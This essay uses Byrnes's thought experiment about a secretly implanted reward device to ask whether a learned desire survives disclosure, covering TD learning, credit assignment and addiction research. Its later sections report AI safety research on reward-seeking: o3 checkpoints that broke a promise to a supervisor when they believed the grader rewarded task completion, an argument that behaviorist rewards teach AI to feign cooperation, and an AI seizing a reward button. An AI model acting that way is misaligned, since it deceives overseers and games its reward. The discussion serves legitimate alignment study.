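# Whether a learned desire lasts after its owner discovers it was implanted

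## The story of the hidden brain implant

The Secret Remote-control Cloud Story is a thought experiment about what happens to a desire once its owner learns that someone else produced it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, published it in February 2025 in *Self-dialogue*, an essay in which an optimist and a pessimist argue over what an AI agent trained by rewards would come to want. The story takes up a few lines of the essay and is about a human, not an AI. Its question is much older than the essay. People acquire most of their tastes through experience, seldom know how, and sometimes learn that someone arranged the experience. Psychologists who study conditioning, clinicians who treat addiction and philosophers who write about autonomy have each worked on some part of the question.

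In the first version, an experimenter has secretly implanted a radio-controlled device in your brain's reward system. The device is a tool for what researchers call wireheading, which means obtaining reward by acting directly on the reward mechanism, without its normal triggers. The experimenter watches from behind a one-way mirror and presses a button whenever you look at wispy clouds. The optimist claims that you would end up liking wispy clouds.

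The pessimist raises two objections. The first is that you would come to like looking at clouds, which is narrower than liking clouds, and the optimist accepts this correction. The second is that an advanced AI would understand its own situation, including whatever produces its rewards, while the person in the story doesn't know about the implant. So the optimist changes the story to let the person find out. The training goes as before, but some time later the experimenter comes out from behind the mirror and mentions that there is a radio-controlled implant in your head. This report uses "disclosure" to mean the moment when a person is told, and believes, that hidden manipulation produced a desire.

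The optimist says you "definitely don't immediately stop wanting to look at wispy clouds". He suggests you may never stop, but he is "not too sure" of this.

The pessimist asks, "does it matter whether it's immediate or eventual?" He then admits that he has lost the thread, and the two return to their main dispute, which is whether an agent that learns of a reward button will want to seize it. The optimist thinks it would not, or at least would not want only that. They go on to other examples, and neither says more about whether the cloud-watching would last in the long run.

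How long the desire lasts after the confession matters because, for all that time, it influences the person's decisions, including whether to have the device removed. Over ten years it may determine where she lives and how she spends her weekends, whereas a desire that fades within an afternoon is only a curiosity.

Nobody has run the experiment, so the optimist's verdict rests on an intuition about people and a theory of how brains learn. Byrnes wrote both voices in the dialogue, and he warns that when one of them gives up an argument, this means only that he personally stopped believing it.

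### Reward, value and belief

The theory is reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn what to do from rewards. Byrnes holds that the human brain runs a version of it, and the cloud story is easiest to understand in its terms.

Here, "reward" means the signal that trains the system by marking what just happened as good or bad. Eating when hungry triggers a positive signal, and stubbing a toe triggers a negative one. The signal is separate from the meal and not quite the same as the pleasure, which on Byrnes's account comes slightly later.

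The value function is the learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is. It is why a bakery window attracts someone who has eaten there before, even though she hasn't tasted anything today. The agent uses this estimate when it chooses. Byrnes stresses that the value function, not the reward, therefore determines what an agent wants and tries to do.

An agent also has a world-model, its learned beliefs about what exists and what leads to what. In a later essay, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, which changes the listener's world-model but not her desires.

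Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the process that changes desires. After each experience, it moves the value function a little towards the reward that actually came. If someone tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant, she wants to do it again, and Byrnes counts this as a new desire. TD learning can also remove desires. A depressed person may find that things she used to enjoy have become unpleasant, and stop wanting to do them, without learning any new fact about them. A desire can last even if the reward doesn't come every time. Byrnes says he still has an urge to check his phone for "likes" on social media, though there usually aren't any.

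Each time the person looks at a cloud, the experimenter presses the button and she receives a reward. TD learning then slightly raises the estimated value of looking at clouds. After enough repetitions, the mere thought of going to the window and looking up seems good to her. Her world-model includes clouds, windows and perhaps the fact that she has lately found the sky absorbing, but it doesn't include the device.

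When the man behind the mirror tells her about the implant, she adds him, the device and the button to her world-model all at once. But she has not yet looked at a cloud and found it disappointing, so TD learning has had nothing to learn from, and she still values looking as much as she did before he told her. This is the best case for the confident half of the optimist's verdict.

Byrnes points out a gap in the case in connection with Kampala. A change of belief can alter a decision without changing any desire, because decisions depend both on what seems good and on what the agent expects to happen. Someone who badly wants a pastry stays at home when she hears that the bakery has closed. News of an implant might likewise change what the cloud-watcher does that day, even if the desire to watch clouds has not weakened at all.

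The experimenter can see where the cloud-watcher's eyes point but not what she is thinking, so the reward depends only on her outward behaviour. Byrnes calls this kind of reward "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that refused to discuss thoughts and feelings. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he explains the term and argues that such rewards would teach a human-like AI to feign cooperation. He thinks that many innate human rewards, such as those behind morality, sociability and self-image, respond partly to what a person is thinking. The cloud-watcher is therefore influenced by both the implant's reward and innate drives that can react to the thought of having an implant.

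### Four ways it could go

Her desire to watch clouds might stop as soon as she hears the confession. It might fade, so that she keeps going to the window for some weeks, then notices in the autumn that she has stopped. It might last, so that she still watches clouds at eighty. Or it might fade and later return, perhaps when she visits the room with the mirror again, or for no reason she can name.

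The optimist rules out the desire stopping instantly and thinks it might last. He does not consider that it might fade and later return. This possibility should be considered separately because psychologists know that extinction, the decline of a learned response when the reward that trained it no longer follows, is not always permanent.

These outcomes take different lengths of time to tell apart. Testing the cloud-watcher an hour after the confession can show only whether the desire stopped at once. Finding out whether it fades or lasts takes longer. Until something revives it, a desire that will return looks the same as one that has faded for good. Many experiments on disclosure take their measurements within a single session, so their results can be evidence against an instant stop but can't show what the person will want next year.

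### What it means to say that the desire persists

The word "persists" hides a further difficulty, because at least four things could survive the confession:

- A passing urge. A streak of cirrus crosses the window and her eyes go up before she has thought about it. A camera that tracks her gaze would pick this up.
- A settled choice. She thinks the matter over, with the implant in view, and still keeps Saturday mornings free for the hill with the good sky. What she gives up for the sake of the clouds is the measure here.
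- Felt liking. Looking is pleasant while she does it, and she would say so if someone asked her at that moment.
- Endorsement on reflection. Knowing the whole history, she is content to be a person who likes clouds, and would turn down an offer to remove the liking.

In ordinary life, the urge for a thing, the liking of it and the endorsement of that urge mostly occur together, which is why one word covers all three. Research on addiction shows that they can separate. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, a review of psychological tests that try to capture people's automatic reactions, defines liking as the pleasure a thing causes, and wanting as the quality that makes it grab attention and prompt approach. The two should normally rise and fall together. In addiction, according to the review, wanting stays extremely high long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure, even though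 the addict recognises the harm. The addict would then have an urge for the drug without liking it or endorsing the urge.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, a retrospective by the researchers who proposed the theory behind this distinction, argues more cautiously that repeated drug use amplifies wanting but not liking. The researchers see little evidence that liking usually declines, and they accept some of the blame for readers thinking that the theory required it to. Their claim is enough for the cloud story, because if wanting can grow while pleasure stays the same, the strength of the cloud-watcher's urge is a poor guide to how much she enjoys the view.

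It also casts doubt on the first version of the story. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, reports that stimulating the mesolimbic dopamine system, a pathway that runs to the nucleus accumbens deep in the forebrain, can increase wanting for a stimulus without increasing liking for it. Conversely, when researchers gave people drugs that block dopamine receptors, or lowered their dopamine release through diet, the subjects reported less desire to consume more of a food or drug but rated it as just as pleasurable. The review treats such splits as departures from the norm that often come from artificial interference with dopamine. An implant is clearly artificial interference, but Byrnes places his device in the "brain reward system" without specifying which part. If the device drives dopamine, the person might feel her eyes drawn upwards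 all day but get little pleasure from it, and "liking" would be the wrong word for what the experimenter had produced.

The two voices in *Self-dialogue* also disagree about how an urge relates to a choice. In discussing smokers, the pessimist grants that an old urge would survive new information for a while, but denies that a transient urge would govern a carefully considered decision. The optimist replies that an urge still has some motivational force. They could agree on every fact about the cloud-watcher's first week and still disagree about whether her desire had persisted.

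Endorsement comes up only in passing, through the psychiatric term "ego-dystonic", which describes an urge that its owner feels to be at odds with who she is. The unhappy smoker has such urges, but a cloud-watcher need not, since looking at clouds is cheap and harmless and nobody thinks less of her for it. The cloud story is therefore a mild test, because a desire that survives disclosure there might not survive if it were expensive or shameful.

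The optimist uses the word "wanting", which plainly covers the urge and perhaps the choice. He doesn't say whether looking would still feel good or whether she would be glad of it.

### What Byrnes leaves open

Byrnes needed only a sketch for his purposes, and he left out several details on which the answer depends.

The story leaves open whether the experimenter keeps pressing the button after he confesses. If he does, every look at a cloud still brings reward, and nothing in TD learning would lower the estimate of its value. The desire would then last because the reward continues, even though its owner knows it was implanted. If he switches the device off, each look brings less reward than the value function predicted, and the same process that built the desire begins to weaken it.

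That holds only if she keeps looking at clouds. TD learning corrects its estimates through experience, so if the confession disgusted her so much that she stopped looking up, the old estimate would stay uncorrected until she looked again. On this account, her avoidance could preserve the desire she is trying to get rid of.

Byrnes also does not say how long the training lasted. His description fits both thirty presses in one afternoon and several presses a day for ten years, and few people would expect these to have the same result. Longer training gives the value function more time to settle. It also gives looking at the sky more time to become a habit that doesn't depend on any estimate of its value.

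Over ten years, she may also have learned the names of the cloud types, made friends who care about clouds, or found that fifteen minutes at the window calms her down. These rewards don't depend on the implant, so they would continue after the experimenter switched it off. The implant would then explain how the desire began but have little to do with why it lasts. Learning about the implant could also weaken the desire, if every cirrus cloud now reminds her of the man behind the mirror.

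## What the implanted desire is a desire for

Suppose the cloud-watcher stops going to the window when she hears that the implant is off. If she wanted to look at clouds, her desire has ended. If she wanted the pleasant feeling and looked at clouds to get it, her desire may be as strong as ever, and she has only dropped a method that no longer works. So nobody can judge whether the desire lasts without first deciding what it is a desire for.

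There are at least four candidates. They lead to different behaviour just after the confession, before any new experience has changed her:

| What she wants | If she learns the implant is off | If someone offers her the button |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds | She is still glad that there are clouds, even over an empty sea | It makes no clouds, so she has no use for it |
| Looking at clouds | She keeps going to the window | She has no use for it |
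| The pleasant feeling | She stops going and looks for the feeling elsewhere | She presses it |
| The device's signal | She asks him to switch it back on | She presses it, even if it gives no pleasure |

The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue uses the example of a pillow to argue that the cloud-watcher doesn't desire clouds as such. He likes putting his head on a soft pillow, but doesn't particularly care about soft pillows he can't put his head on. Similarly, the experimenter pressed the button only when the cloud-watcher looked at a cloud, so clouds she never saw had no connection with her reward.

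At first she can't want the device's signal, because she has never heard of the device. Byrnes argues that a person can only want something she has a concept of. She might find an unfamiliar thing rewarding if she came across it, but she can't want it or plan to get it beforehand. She does have a concept of feeling good, so until the confession the serious candidates for what she wants are looking at clouds and the pleasant feeling. The confession adds the signal as a third candidate.

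She may also want several of these things at once. Byrnes doubts that the brain keeps a firm distinction between what we want for its own sake and what we want as a means. When he got his first smartphone, he took it out of his pocket only to check Twitter. After a while he was taking it out without knowing why. Looking at clouds could become attractive in the same way, even if it began as a means to a feeling.

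### How looking at clouds gets the credit

Credit assignment is the process that decides which thing or action preceding a reward comes to seem good. Byrnes's first approximation of how it works is that whatever thought is active at that moment gets the credit. In the cloud story, this happens in a few steps:

1. She looks up, and her mind is on the wispy clouds. She may also be half aware of a radio in the next room.
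2. The experimenter presses the button and the reward arrives, although she had no reason to expect one.
3. Her value function rises a little for everything she had in mind, including the radio.
4. On later occasions the radio is off, or it plays while she reads and no reward comes. Looking at clouds is the one thing that precedes every reward, so it keeps its credit and the radio loses what it had.
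5. As she comes to expect the reward, it surprises her less, and each press changes her less.

The last step follows from the arithmetic of TD learning. In the simplest form of TD learning, each experience moves her estimate a fixed fraction of the way from the reward she expected to the reward she received. If the reward is worth 10 and the fraction is one tenth, her estimate goes from 0 to 1 after the first look, then to 1.9, then to 2.71, and keeps approaching 10 in smaller and smaller steps.

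None of this requires the cloud-watcher to be right about the cause, and she gets it wrong hundreds of times. Byrnes retells a story about the same kind of mistake from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, took them for love, and found out that evening that she was coming down with flu. Barrett had noticed the date, so she attributed the feeling to it.

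After the confession, she also can't simply decide that the credit belongs to the implant. Byrnes thinks people can influence how credit is assigned only indirectly, much as someone can bring on tears by thinking of something sad.

Frequent pairing with a reward is not always enough to make something seem good. Psychologists who study conditioning have found that a cue gains little value if it adds no new information, an effect called blocking. Suppose that for a month a lamp has come on just before every reward, so that the lamp alone leads her to expect the full 10. The experimenter then arranges for her to be looking at clouds whenever the lamp comes on. The reward is still the 10 she expected, so TD learning has no difference to correct, and the clouds gain almost no value, however often she sees them. Byrnes calls this the "Finders Keepers" side of credit assignment. If the lamp and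 the clouds had appeared together from the start, they would have shared the credit.

Blocking may protect her interest in clouds after the confession. Suppose the experimenter now sits beside her and presses the button in plain view every time she looks up at them. The button is new and hard to miss, but the clouds already lead her to expect the reward, so the sight of the button should gain little value. If he sometimes presses it while she is looking at the floor, or forgets to press it when she sees a cloud, his presses will predict the reward better than the clouds do, and TD learning will slowly shift value from the clouds to the sight of him pressing the button.

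### Cookies and massage chairs

The pessimist opens the dialogue with the Cookie Story, which seems to show the opposite. In it, a machine gives you a delicious cookie whenever there is a wispy cloud overhead. You want the cookies and don't come to want the clouds. If you could break into the machine and take the cookies with no bad consequences, you would, and you would never think about clouds again. The pessimist infers that an AI would treat its reward the same way and grab the reward button.

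The optimist answers, and the pessimist agrees, that the cookie takes most of the credit for the reward and leaves little for the clouds, because it is a visible object that comes just before the reward and reliably predicts it. In the cloud story the device is hidden, so nothing visible comes between the look and the reward. Both stories follow the same rule, and neither shows that people want reward itself, since even someone who steals cookies wants the cookies.

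The Cookie Story also overstates how completely the clouds would stop mattering. Byrnes's phone became attractive although it was only a step on the way to Twitter, and a cloud that signals a cookie could become attractive in the same way. But the story does show that this attraction might matter little once the cookies are available without the clouds.

It also shows how much the object of the desire depends on keeping the implant secret. The optimist concedes that an AI which can see someone openly pressing a reward button will end up wanting to grab the button or force the person to press it. If the one-way mirror had been badly made, and the cloud-watcher had seen a hand move before each reward from the first day, she might have learned to care about the hand.

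Later the pessimist tries the Massage Chair Story. In it, a button gives you the same good bodily feeling as a massage chair by acting directly on your brain, and the two don't differ in health effects, price or risk of addiction. He claims that you would then have no preference at all between them. If so, you wanted the feeling, and the chair was only a way to get it. By analogy, the cloud-watcher would happily swap her window for the device.

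The optimist doubts that anyone can imagine the case properly, because people can't simply set aside their opinions about massage chairs and the sort of person who uses one, as the story requires. He also points out that a massage lasts for some time and has a distinct bodily feeling, which probably gets most of the credit, leaving very little for the chair. His best point is that the pessimist describes the button as supplying a good bodily feeling, when it should supply only reward, without any sensation. The story is persuasive only because the button provides what people who like massages already want.

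Whether the cloud story resembles the massage chair depends on what the implant feels like. If each press sends a warm flush down her neck, she may come to want the flush, because it is noticeable and reliable. If the press has no feeling of its own and just makes looking at clouds satisfying, there is no separate sensation for her to want instead of the view. Byrnes seems to have the second case in mind, since he compares this kind of reward to swallowing food when hungry, which just feels satisfying. On his account, pleasure also follows the reward, so its timing makes it unlikely to get credit for predicting the reward.

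The cloud story also has a weakness, which the pessimist raises in more general terms. Learning tends to make the value function a better predictor of reward, and clouds were only a proxy for the experimenter's decision to press. While he is hidden, she can't learn a better predictor. Once she knows about him, she can form the idea of "clouds while he is watching", and if he takes a day off each week, that idea will predict her rewards better than clouds alone. But this would change what she wants only after she had experienced several of his days off.

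### Whether she would want the button

The confession also tells her about a button that could reward her at any time. Byrnes argues that knowing this isn't enough to make her want to press it.

His example is cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels more or less nothing when he imagines taking it. His world-model contains the fact that cocaine is rewarding, but his value function has had no experience of it. He observes that people become addicted to cocaine after using it, not after reading about it. Likewise, the cloud-watcher would judge the plan to press the button by the value function she already has.

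Byrnes relates this to a distinction the AI researcher Abram Demski draws between two kinds of agent, each with a box that scores outcomes. The first kind predicts what score the box will display and tries to make it as high as possible, so it will tamper with the box if it can. The second kind uses the box to judge possible futures, including futures in which someone has altered the box. It sees no benefit in altering the box, because it judges the result by the box as it is now. Byrnes thinks humans are closer to the second kind, except that experience keeps adjusting the box.

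The cocaine example only partly fits the cloud-watcher, because Byrnes has never taken cocaine, while the cloud-watcher has had the implant's reward hundreds of times. She is more like someone who has drunk tea containing a stimulant for years and now learns the stimulant's name. Credit assignment will have made the tea attractive to her, while the name means little. But she can reason that the stimulant made her mornings so pleasant, and if she likes feeling good, that thought has some appeal.

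Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, the wish for more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, the wish for more reward no matter what one must give up for it. He roughly equates the weak drive with wanting to feel good, and thinks almost everyone has it. He thinks almost nobody has the strong drive, because a person lacks it as soon as credit assignment has made even one other thing seem good. By this definition, even someone who would give up her job and her friends for the reward button, but not her view of the sky, lacks the strong drive. The optimist's main claim, that she would not want to grab the button, is more useful than the claim that she lacks the strong drive.

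All this applies only before the first press. In experiments on wireheading, rats with a wire in the brain pressed a lever for 24 hours without stopping to eat, drink or rest. Byrnes expects that anyone who tried the button would get hooked too, because TD learning could then use direct experience. The cloud-watcher might therefore be safe from the button for years, then lose interest in everything else after pressing it once out of curiosity.

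A commenter challenged this reasoning in an online discussion of another of Byrnes's essays. Byrnes had described an AI that gets a reward whenever someone presses a button on the wall. He expected it to want the button pressed, and to seize the button if it could, but not to break open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even though that would produce the same reward.

The commenter found this brittle. A very stupid agent would enjoy watching videos of the button, a cleverer one would care about the real button, and one cleverer still would notice the wire from the button to its own reward circuit. With each increase in intelligence, the agent would "turn its gaze slightly closer to the reward itself". The commenter saw no reason why it should stop at the button, where its designers want it to stop.

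Byrnes replied that the agent already understands the wire, and may even have a drawer full of similar buttons that it wires up for its own projects. It learns to stop caring about videos by watching one and getting no reward, not by being clever, and it has had no such experience with the wire. If pressing the real button seems to it the best thing in the world, then shorting the wire looks like a plan to destroy that thing and brainwash itself into not minding. The agent has made no factual error that more intelligence would correct. Byrnes added that he considers himself fairly smart and still doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs.

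This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone moves a desire from the button to the wire. It is less reassuring, since Byrnes agrees that an agent that once shorted the wire would want to do it again, and an agent that tries many things may do it by accident. The commenter also suggested a different reason why Byrnes avoids drugs, which is that evolution gave people an attachment to the real world that learning from reward would not have produced. If he is right, we may be right to expect the cloud-watcher to leave the button alone, but this tells us little about an AI without that evolved attachment.

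### When training makes an agent think about reward

Since 2025, AI safety researchers have studied the related question of when reinforcement learning produces a language model that thinks about the reward process itself. They call such a model a reward-seeker. Byrnes restricts his argument to AI that learns much as a brain does, so their results don't settle his dispute, but they are relevant to what the commenter said about cleverer agents.

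*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, explains why behaviour in training doesn't reveal what a desire is for. Training strengthens whatever leads to rewarded behaviour. A model that wants reward will behave well, but so will a model that sees reward as a way to gain influence for some other end, and so will a model with a patchwork of narrow motives that happen to cover all its tasks. The same problem arises with the cloud-watcher while the implant is on, because she goes to the window whether she wants the view or the feeling. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later piece by the same author, says that the account leaves out the effect of reflection and deliberation. That is a serious gap here, because learning about a hidden implant is likely to make anyone reflect.

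A patchwork of narrow motives works less well when the tasks keep changing. *Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, turns this thought into a small mathematical model. Its author sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds: those in which the AI reasons about how to get reward, and those in which it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of an attempt of the first kind, then on any one task

expected reward = *p* × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − *p*) × (local skill)

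Each skill is the average reward from attempts of that kind. The second skill is called "local" because it consists of habits that suit one task and may be useless on another. Suppose *p* is 1%, reward-seeking attempts earn 0.6 on average, and the others earn 0.3. Training will favour reward-seeking because it earns more. But 99% of the attempts are practice for the local skill, which may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. On a single task, reward-seeking prevails only if it starts with an advantage and the local skill improves slowly, or if reward-seeking improves very fast.

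Adding more tasks changes the result because the essay assumes that improvement on one task carries over to others. In the main example, reasoning about reward carries over well and local skill hardly at all, so each added task works like faster learning for reward-seeking. Above some number of different tasks, which the essay calls the critical diversity, reward-seeking takes over even if it was very rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more tasks it needs to take over, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Simulations with up to 10,000 tasks of varying similarity gave the same pattern, provided that reward-seeking had an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as local skill.

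Those provisos come close to assuming the conclusion. The author also assumes that either skill can eventually reach a perfect score and that getting better at one doesn't help with the other, and calls the second assumption "probably pretty unrealistic". A reader objected that the model leaves out the effort of learning a skill, although an AI might not learn reward-seeking if it also had to learn every local skill. Nobody has yet fitted the model to a real training run, and the author advises against taking its details too seriously.

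Even so, it suggests that the cloud-watcher would gain nothing by thinking about the experimenter, because she has only one task and "look at the clouds" already earns her every reward. Suppose instead that he rewarded clouds on Monday, humming on Tuesday and red shoes on Wednesday. Someone who had learned to ask what he wanted each day would do better than someone who had learned to like clouds, humming and shoes, and would also have much more reason to care about the button when he told her about it.

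In a second model, from Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), two motives lead to equally rewarded behaviour. Training strengthens each motive in proportion to how often it already drives behaviour, so whichever is more common at the start increases its lead. Runs that end with different motives look identical throughout training and differ only in new situations. But if one course of action is rewarded even slightly more than another, enough training will eventually favour it, however rare it was at first. A cloud-watcher who began by enjoying the view might go on enjoying it simply because she began that way, unless something else was rewarded more.

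Experiments with real models give the commenter some support. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training, before any safety training. Further training on invented documents gave some copies the false belief that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and gave others the reverse belief. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late copy broke it 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early copy the figures were 40% and 24%, so more training had made the model's behaviour depend more on what it thought would earn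 reward.

The change also appears in the models' written reasoning. In a post for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya report that o3 reasoned more and more about rewards and oversight as this training went on, even on tasks where its reasoning did not get longer. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which the prompt asks for one kind of number and a stray note hints that another kind will earn a reward. Copies from later in training followed the hint more often, including when the note called the reward a "score" or a "grade", but not when it called it a "cost" or a "loss". They were responding to the word's meaning, not merely to the presence of a hint.

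The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* disputes that such models pursue reward as a goal, arguing that the language model Opus behaves as if it were "just obeying an overpowering urge". A fixed urge does not easily explain the promise-breaking results, at least for o3, because the behaviour changed so much with the belief. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that it may be hard to establish whether o3 wanted reward for its own sake, because a model that wants reward as a means to something else can reason in the same way.

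In terms of the dispute about the wall, these models had learned to care about the button or the person who presses it. Højmark and colleagues made the models choose between a grader's wishes and those of users or developers, but never offered them a way to set their own reward directly. The results therefore leave open whether such a model would do so if it could.

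## Whether the desire stops as soon as the truth is known

Suppose the secret training has made the cloud-watcher want to look at clouds, and not just to have a pleasant feeling. The optimist's case that this desire survives the moment of the confession then has four premises:

1. Hearing about the implant changes her world-model.
2. How much clouds attract her depends on her value function, which is separate from her world-model.
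3. Only reward changes the value function.
4. Between the confession and her next look at a cloud, she gets no reward that could change the value she puts on looking.

Clouds therefore attract her as much just after the confession as just before it. This reasoning doesn't establish how much they will attract her over the next week, when she will be looking at clouds again.

The claim about her world-model needs little defence, since disclosure by definition includes believing what one hears. The claim that no relevant reward arrives is weaker, because the confession is frightening, and in Byrnes's terms a fright brings a negative reward. Credit assignment will attribute that reward to whatever she is thinking about, and the experimenter has just made her think of clouds. In the earlier arithmetic, a fright worth −10 would lower the value of looking from about 10 to 8, which leaves most of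 the desire in place.

The separation between desires and beliefs is harder to assess. In *Self-dialogue*, Byrnes describes someone walking towards a door. If he expects a swarm of angry bees behind it, the plan to open it seems bad, and if he expects his best friend, it seems good. His belief changes the plan's appeal even though the door and his value function stay the same, because the value function scores thoughts and a new belief changes which thoughts come up. The pessimist bases his case on this. The cloud-watcher's value function may score the thought of a cloud exactly as it did yesterday, but if that thought now also brings to mind the man behind the mirror, the total may be different.

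### The smoker who switches at once

In his example, the E-cig Revelation Story, you smoke but have never heard of e-cigarettes. A friend tells you that they satisfy in all the same ways as your usual brand but are cheaper and healthier. If you believe him, you will want to try them, even though you have never had any reward from one.

The optimist accepts this, but points to the urge you would still feel at the sight of your old brand. The pessimist dismisses it as a "transient urge" and offers a stricter version of the story, in which you believe your friend with complete certainty and he offers to replace your cigarettes with e-cigarettes permanently. The pessimist is sure you would agree, and thinks you would do so even if smoking and vaping were equally good for your self-image and the only gain was something dull, such as less asthma at night.

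He supports this with the general rule that, in a brain-like system, updates to the world-model always override updates to the value function. For example, once you have seen that your wallet is empty, you don't keep opening it in the hope of finding it full of money. On his account, wishful thinking works indirectly, because desires affect where people look and therefore which evidence they get. Changed beliefs disturb the old motivations every time they come to mind, and he sets no limit on how strong the disturbance can be. Urges that no longer fit the beliefs last only through a transition period.

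The wallet is a poor example for his purpose. It shows that wanting money doesn't make anyone believe she has it, but a person with an empty wallet still wants it to be full.

When the optimist asks him to explain step by step why the smoker switches, the pessimist uses a metaphor he calls "valence paint". Valence is Byrnes's word for how good or bad something seems. To the person concerned, the goodness seems to belong to the thing itself, as if someone had painted it on. In fact the value function supplies it. The explanation goes like this:

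1. The smoker's world-model is a network of linked ideas. Around the idea of a cigarette are its look, its smell, its taste and how he feels while smoking. Some of these have good paint, some have bad paint and some have none.
2. Years of smoking have made the links between the cigarette and these ideas strong.
3. His friend's news adds a new idea, the e-cigarette. It has no paint of its own, but the news links it to every idea with good paint around the cigarette.
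4. Because he believes his friend completely, the new links are as strong as the ones he built up by smoking.
5. He imagines smoking and then imagines vaping, and the two seem equally good. But vaping also has links to health and to saving money, so it wins.

None of these steps changes the value function. The new plan appeals to the smoker only because beliefs link it to things the smoker already liked. This explains how news can create a strong motive within seconds even if only reward can change that function.

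The optimist objects that the pessimist's explanation implies something they both reject. AI safety researchers often discuss an imaginary agent that wants only paperclips. Suppose it learned of a button that supplied all the reward it gets from making paperclips, with less trouble. The optimist and the pessimist have always held that the agent would refuse to press it, because it judges plans by how many paperclips they produce and the button produces none. Yet the pessimist's reasoning implies that it should give up paperclips and press the button.

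The pessimist admits that something has gone wrong and asks what. The optimist replies that the network is missing an idea. There is paint on the taste and the feeling, but also on the thought "this is an actual cigarette", and nothing can link an e-cigarette to that thought. The pessimist accepts this. He also accepts that even a perfect imitation of a cigarette would be a bad model for a reward button, because pressing the button has very different effects from doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

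The pessimist is still puzzled, because he expects the smoker to take the deal. The optimist answers that the smoker may well take it, but only if the wish for an actual cigarette is weaker than the wish for better health, which the pessimist has assumed without argument. Suppose the satisfaction of smoking, which vaping also provides, is worth 10, the health and savings are worth 3, and having an actual cigarette is worth 2. Vaping is then worth 13 and smoking 12. If having an actual cigarette is worth 4 instead, smoking is worth 14 and vaping is still worth 13. The story doesn't establish which numbers are right. The optimist never accepts that the urge is transient, and the two move on to massage chairs without resolving the question.

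The smoker's friend tells him about a better way to get what he likes, whereas the experimenter tells the cloud-watcher where her liking came from, which gives her nothing to switch to. If the experimenter then offers her the button, the smoker's reasoning begins to apply, but the button can't be linked to the thought "these are actual clouds". And if the implant has no feeling of its own, there may be little else about watching clouds for the button to imitate.

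### A desire that loses the vote

Another story in the dialogue shows why a sudden change of behaviour is weak evidence that a desire has ended. Some brownies on a table look and smell like the ones you have enjoyed all your life, but you don't eat them because a sign warns that someone has poisoned them.

The pessimist is puzzled that these brownies don't seem good, since a lifetime of tasty brownies should have made them seem so. He had earlier explained this by saying that you are not a moron and that your value function has learned what really matters. The optimist offers a simpler explanation. You do feel an urge to eat the brownies, as TD learning predicts, but imagining eating them also makes you expect a painful death, which seems so bad that it outweighs the urge. The pessimist later concedes that his own explanation was sloppy because it included no mechanism.

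The desire for brownies therefore survives the sign, but other motives outweigh it. Someone watching from across the room couldn't distinguish this from a lost desire. You can test which has happened by removing the reason not to eat. If the cook explains that the sign is a joke, and you trust her, you will probably reach for a brownie at once. If a hundred tasteless brownies had worn the desire away, her assurance that these aren't poisoned would make no difference.

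The same test would work on the cloud-watcher. Suppose she closes the curtains that afternoon because she is angry at the experimenter or afraid of what the device might do next. A surgeon then removes the implant, she gets an apology and some money, and by the weekend she is back at the window. She can't have relearned the desire, since nothing has rewarded her for looking at clouds in the meantime. She had the desire all along, but her anger or fear kept her from acting on it.

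This limits what the E-cig Revelation Story can show. The smoker may change his settled choice, switching the same day and never going back, while his passing urge for a cigarette stays much as it was. The optimist's "definitely" is reasonable for the cloud-watcher's urge but too strong for her choice, which could change within minutes for reasons unrelated to how much she likes clouds.

### Desires that rest on a belief

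Some desires should end when their owner learns the truth. Suppose another woman looks at clouds for twenty minutes a day because she has read that it is good for her eyes. She finds it dull. When her optician tells her that it does nothing, she has no reason to go on. In the paint metaphor, all the good paint was on healthy eyes, and looking at clouds had only a link to it, which the optician's news removed.

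The implant made looking at clouds seem good to the cloud-watcher directly, without giving her any such belief. The experimenter pressed a button and never told her that clouds were healthy, rare or beautiful. His confession therefore contradicts nothing her desire depended on, which is the best reason to expect the desire to survive. If he had instead produced the same behaviour by printing a fake magazine article about eyesight, his confession would have ended it immediately.

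Real desires are seldom this free of supporting beliefs. After some months, the cloud-watcher has probably noticed how much time she spends at the window and found an explanation for it. She may have decided that she loves nature, or that she inherited her grandfather's eye for weather. These beliefs would make watching clouds somewhat more appealing, and the confession would remove that added appeal. How much of her desire she lost would depend on how much of it came from the explanation.

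A desire can also stop depending on the belief that created it, as Byrnes's habit of taking out his phone stopped depending on Twitter. The woman who did eye exercises for ten years might likewise keep glancing up long after her optician had corrected her.

The optimist himself raises the hardest case for his argument. Suppose you drink some green soylent and enjoy it, and then someone tells you that it is made of people. You are disgusted at once. The first sip had tasted fine and you didn't need to take another, so learning the fact seems to have destroyed the appeal directly.

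The pessimist explains that disgust is an innate reaction that thoughts can trigger. Part of the brain compares the present thought with things that have caused disgust before, and a match sets off the reaction. In that case, reward still changes the desire, but hearing the news is enough to cause the reward, so the desire can change at the confession, before the next experience.

Whether this would happen to the cloud-watcher depends on what disgusts her. The soylent news is about the drink itself, while the confession is about her brain and the man who interfered with it, not about clouds. She might well find the device revolting and still think the sky looks lovely. But Byrnes also believes that self-image depends on innate reactions to thoughts, so the thought "I look up because he made me" could be unpleasant enough to spoil the view. The argument doesn't rule this out, and how often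 it happens is a question for the experiments on deceived volunteers.

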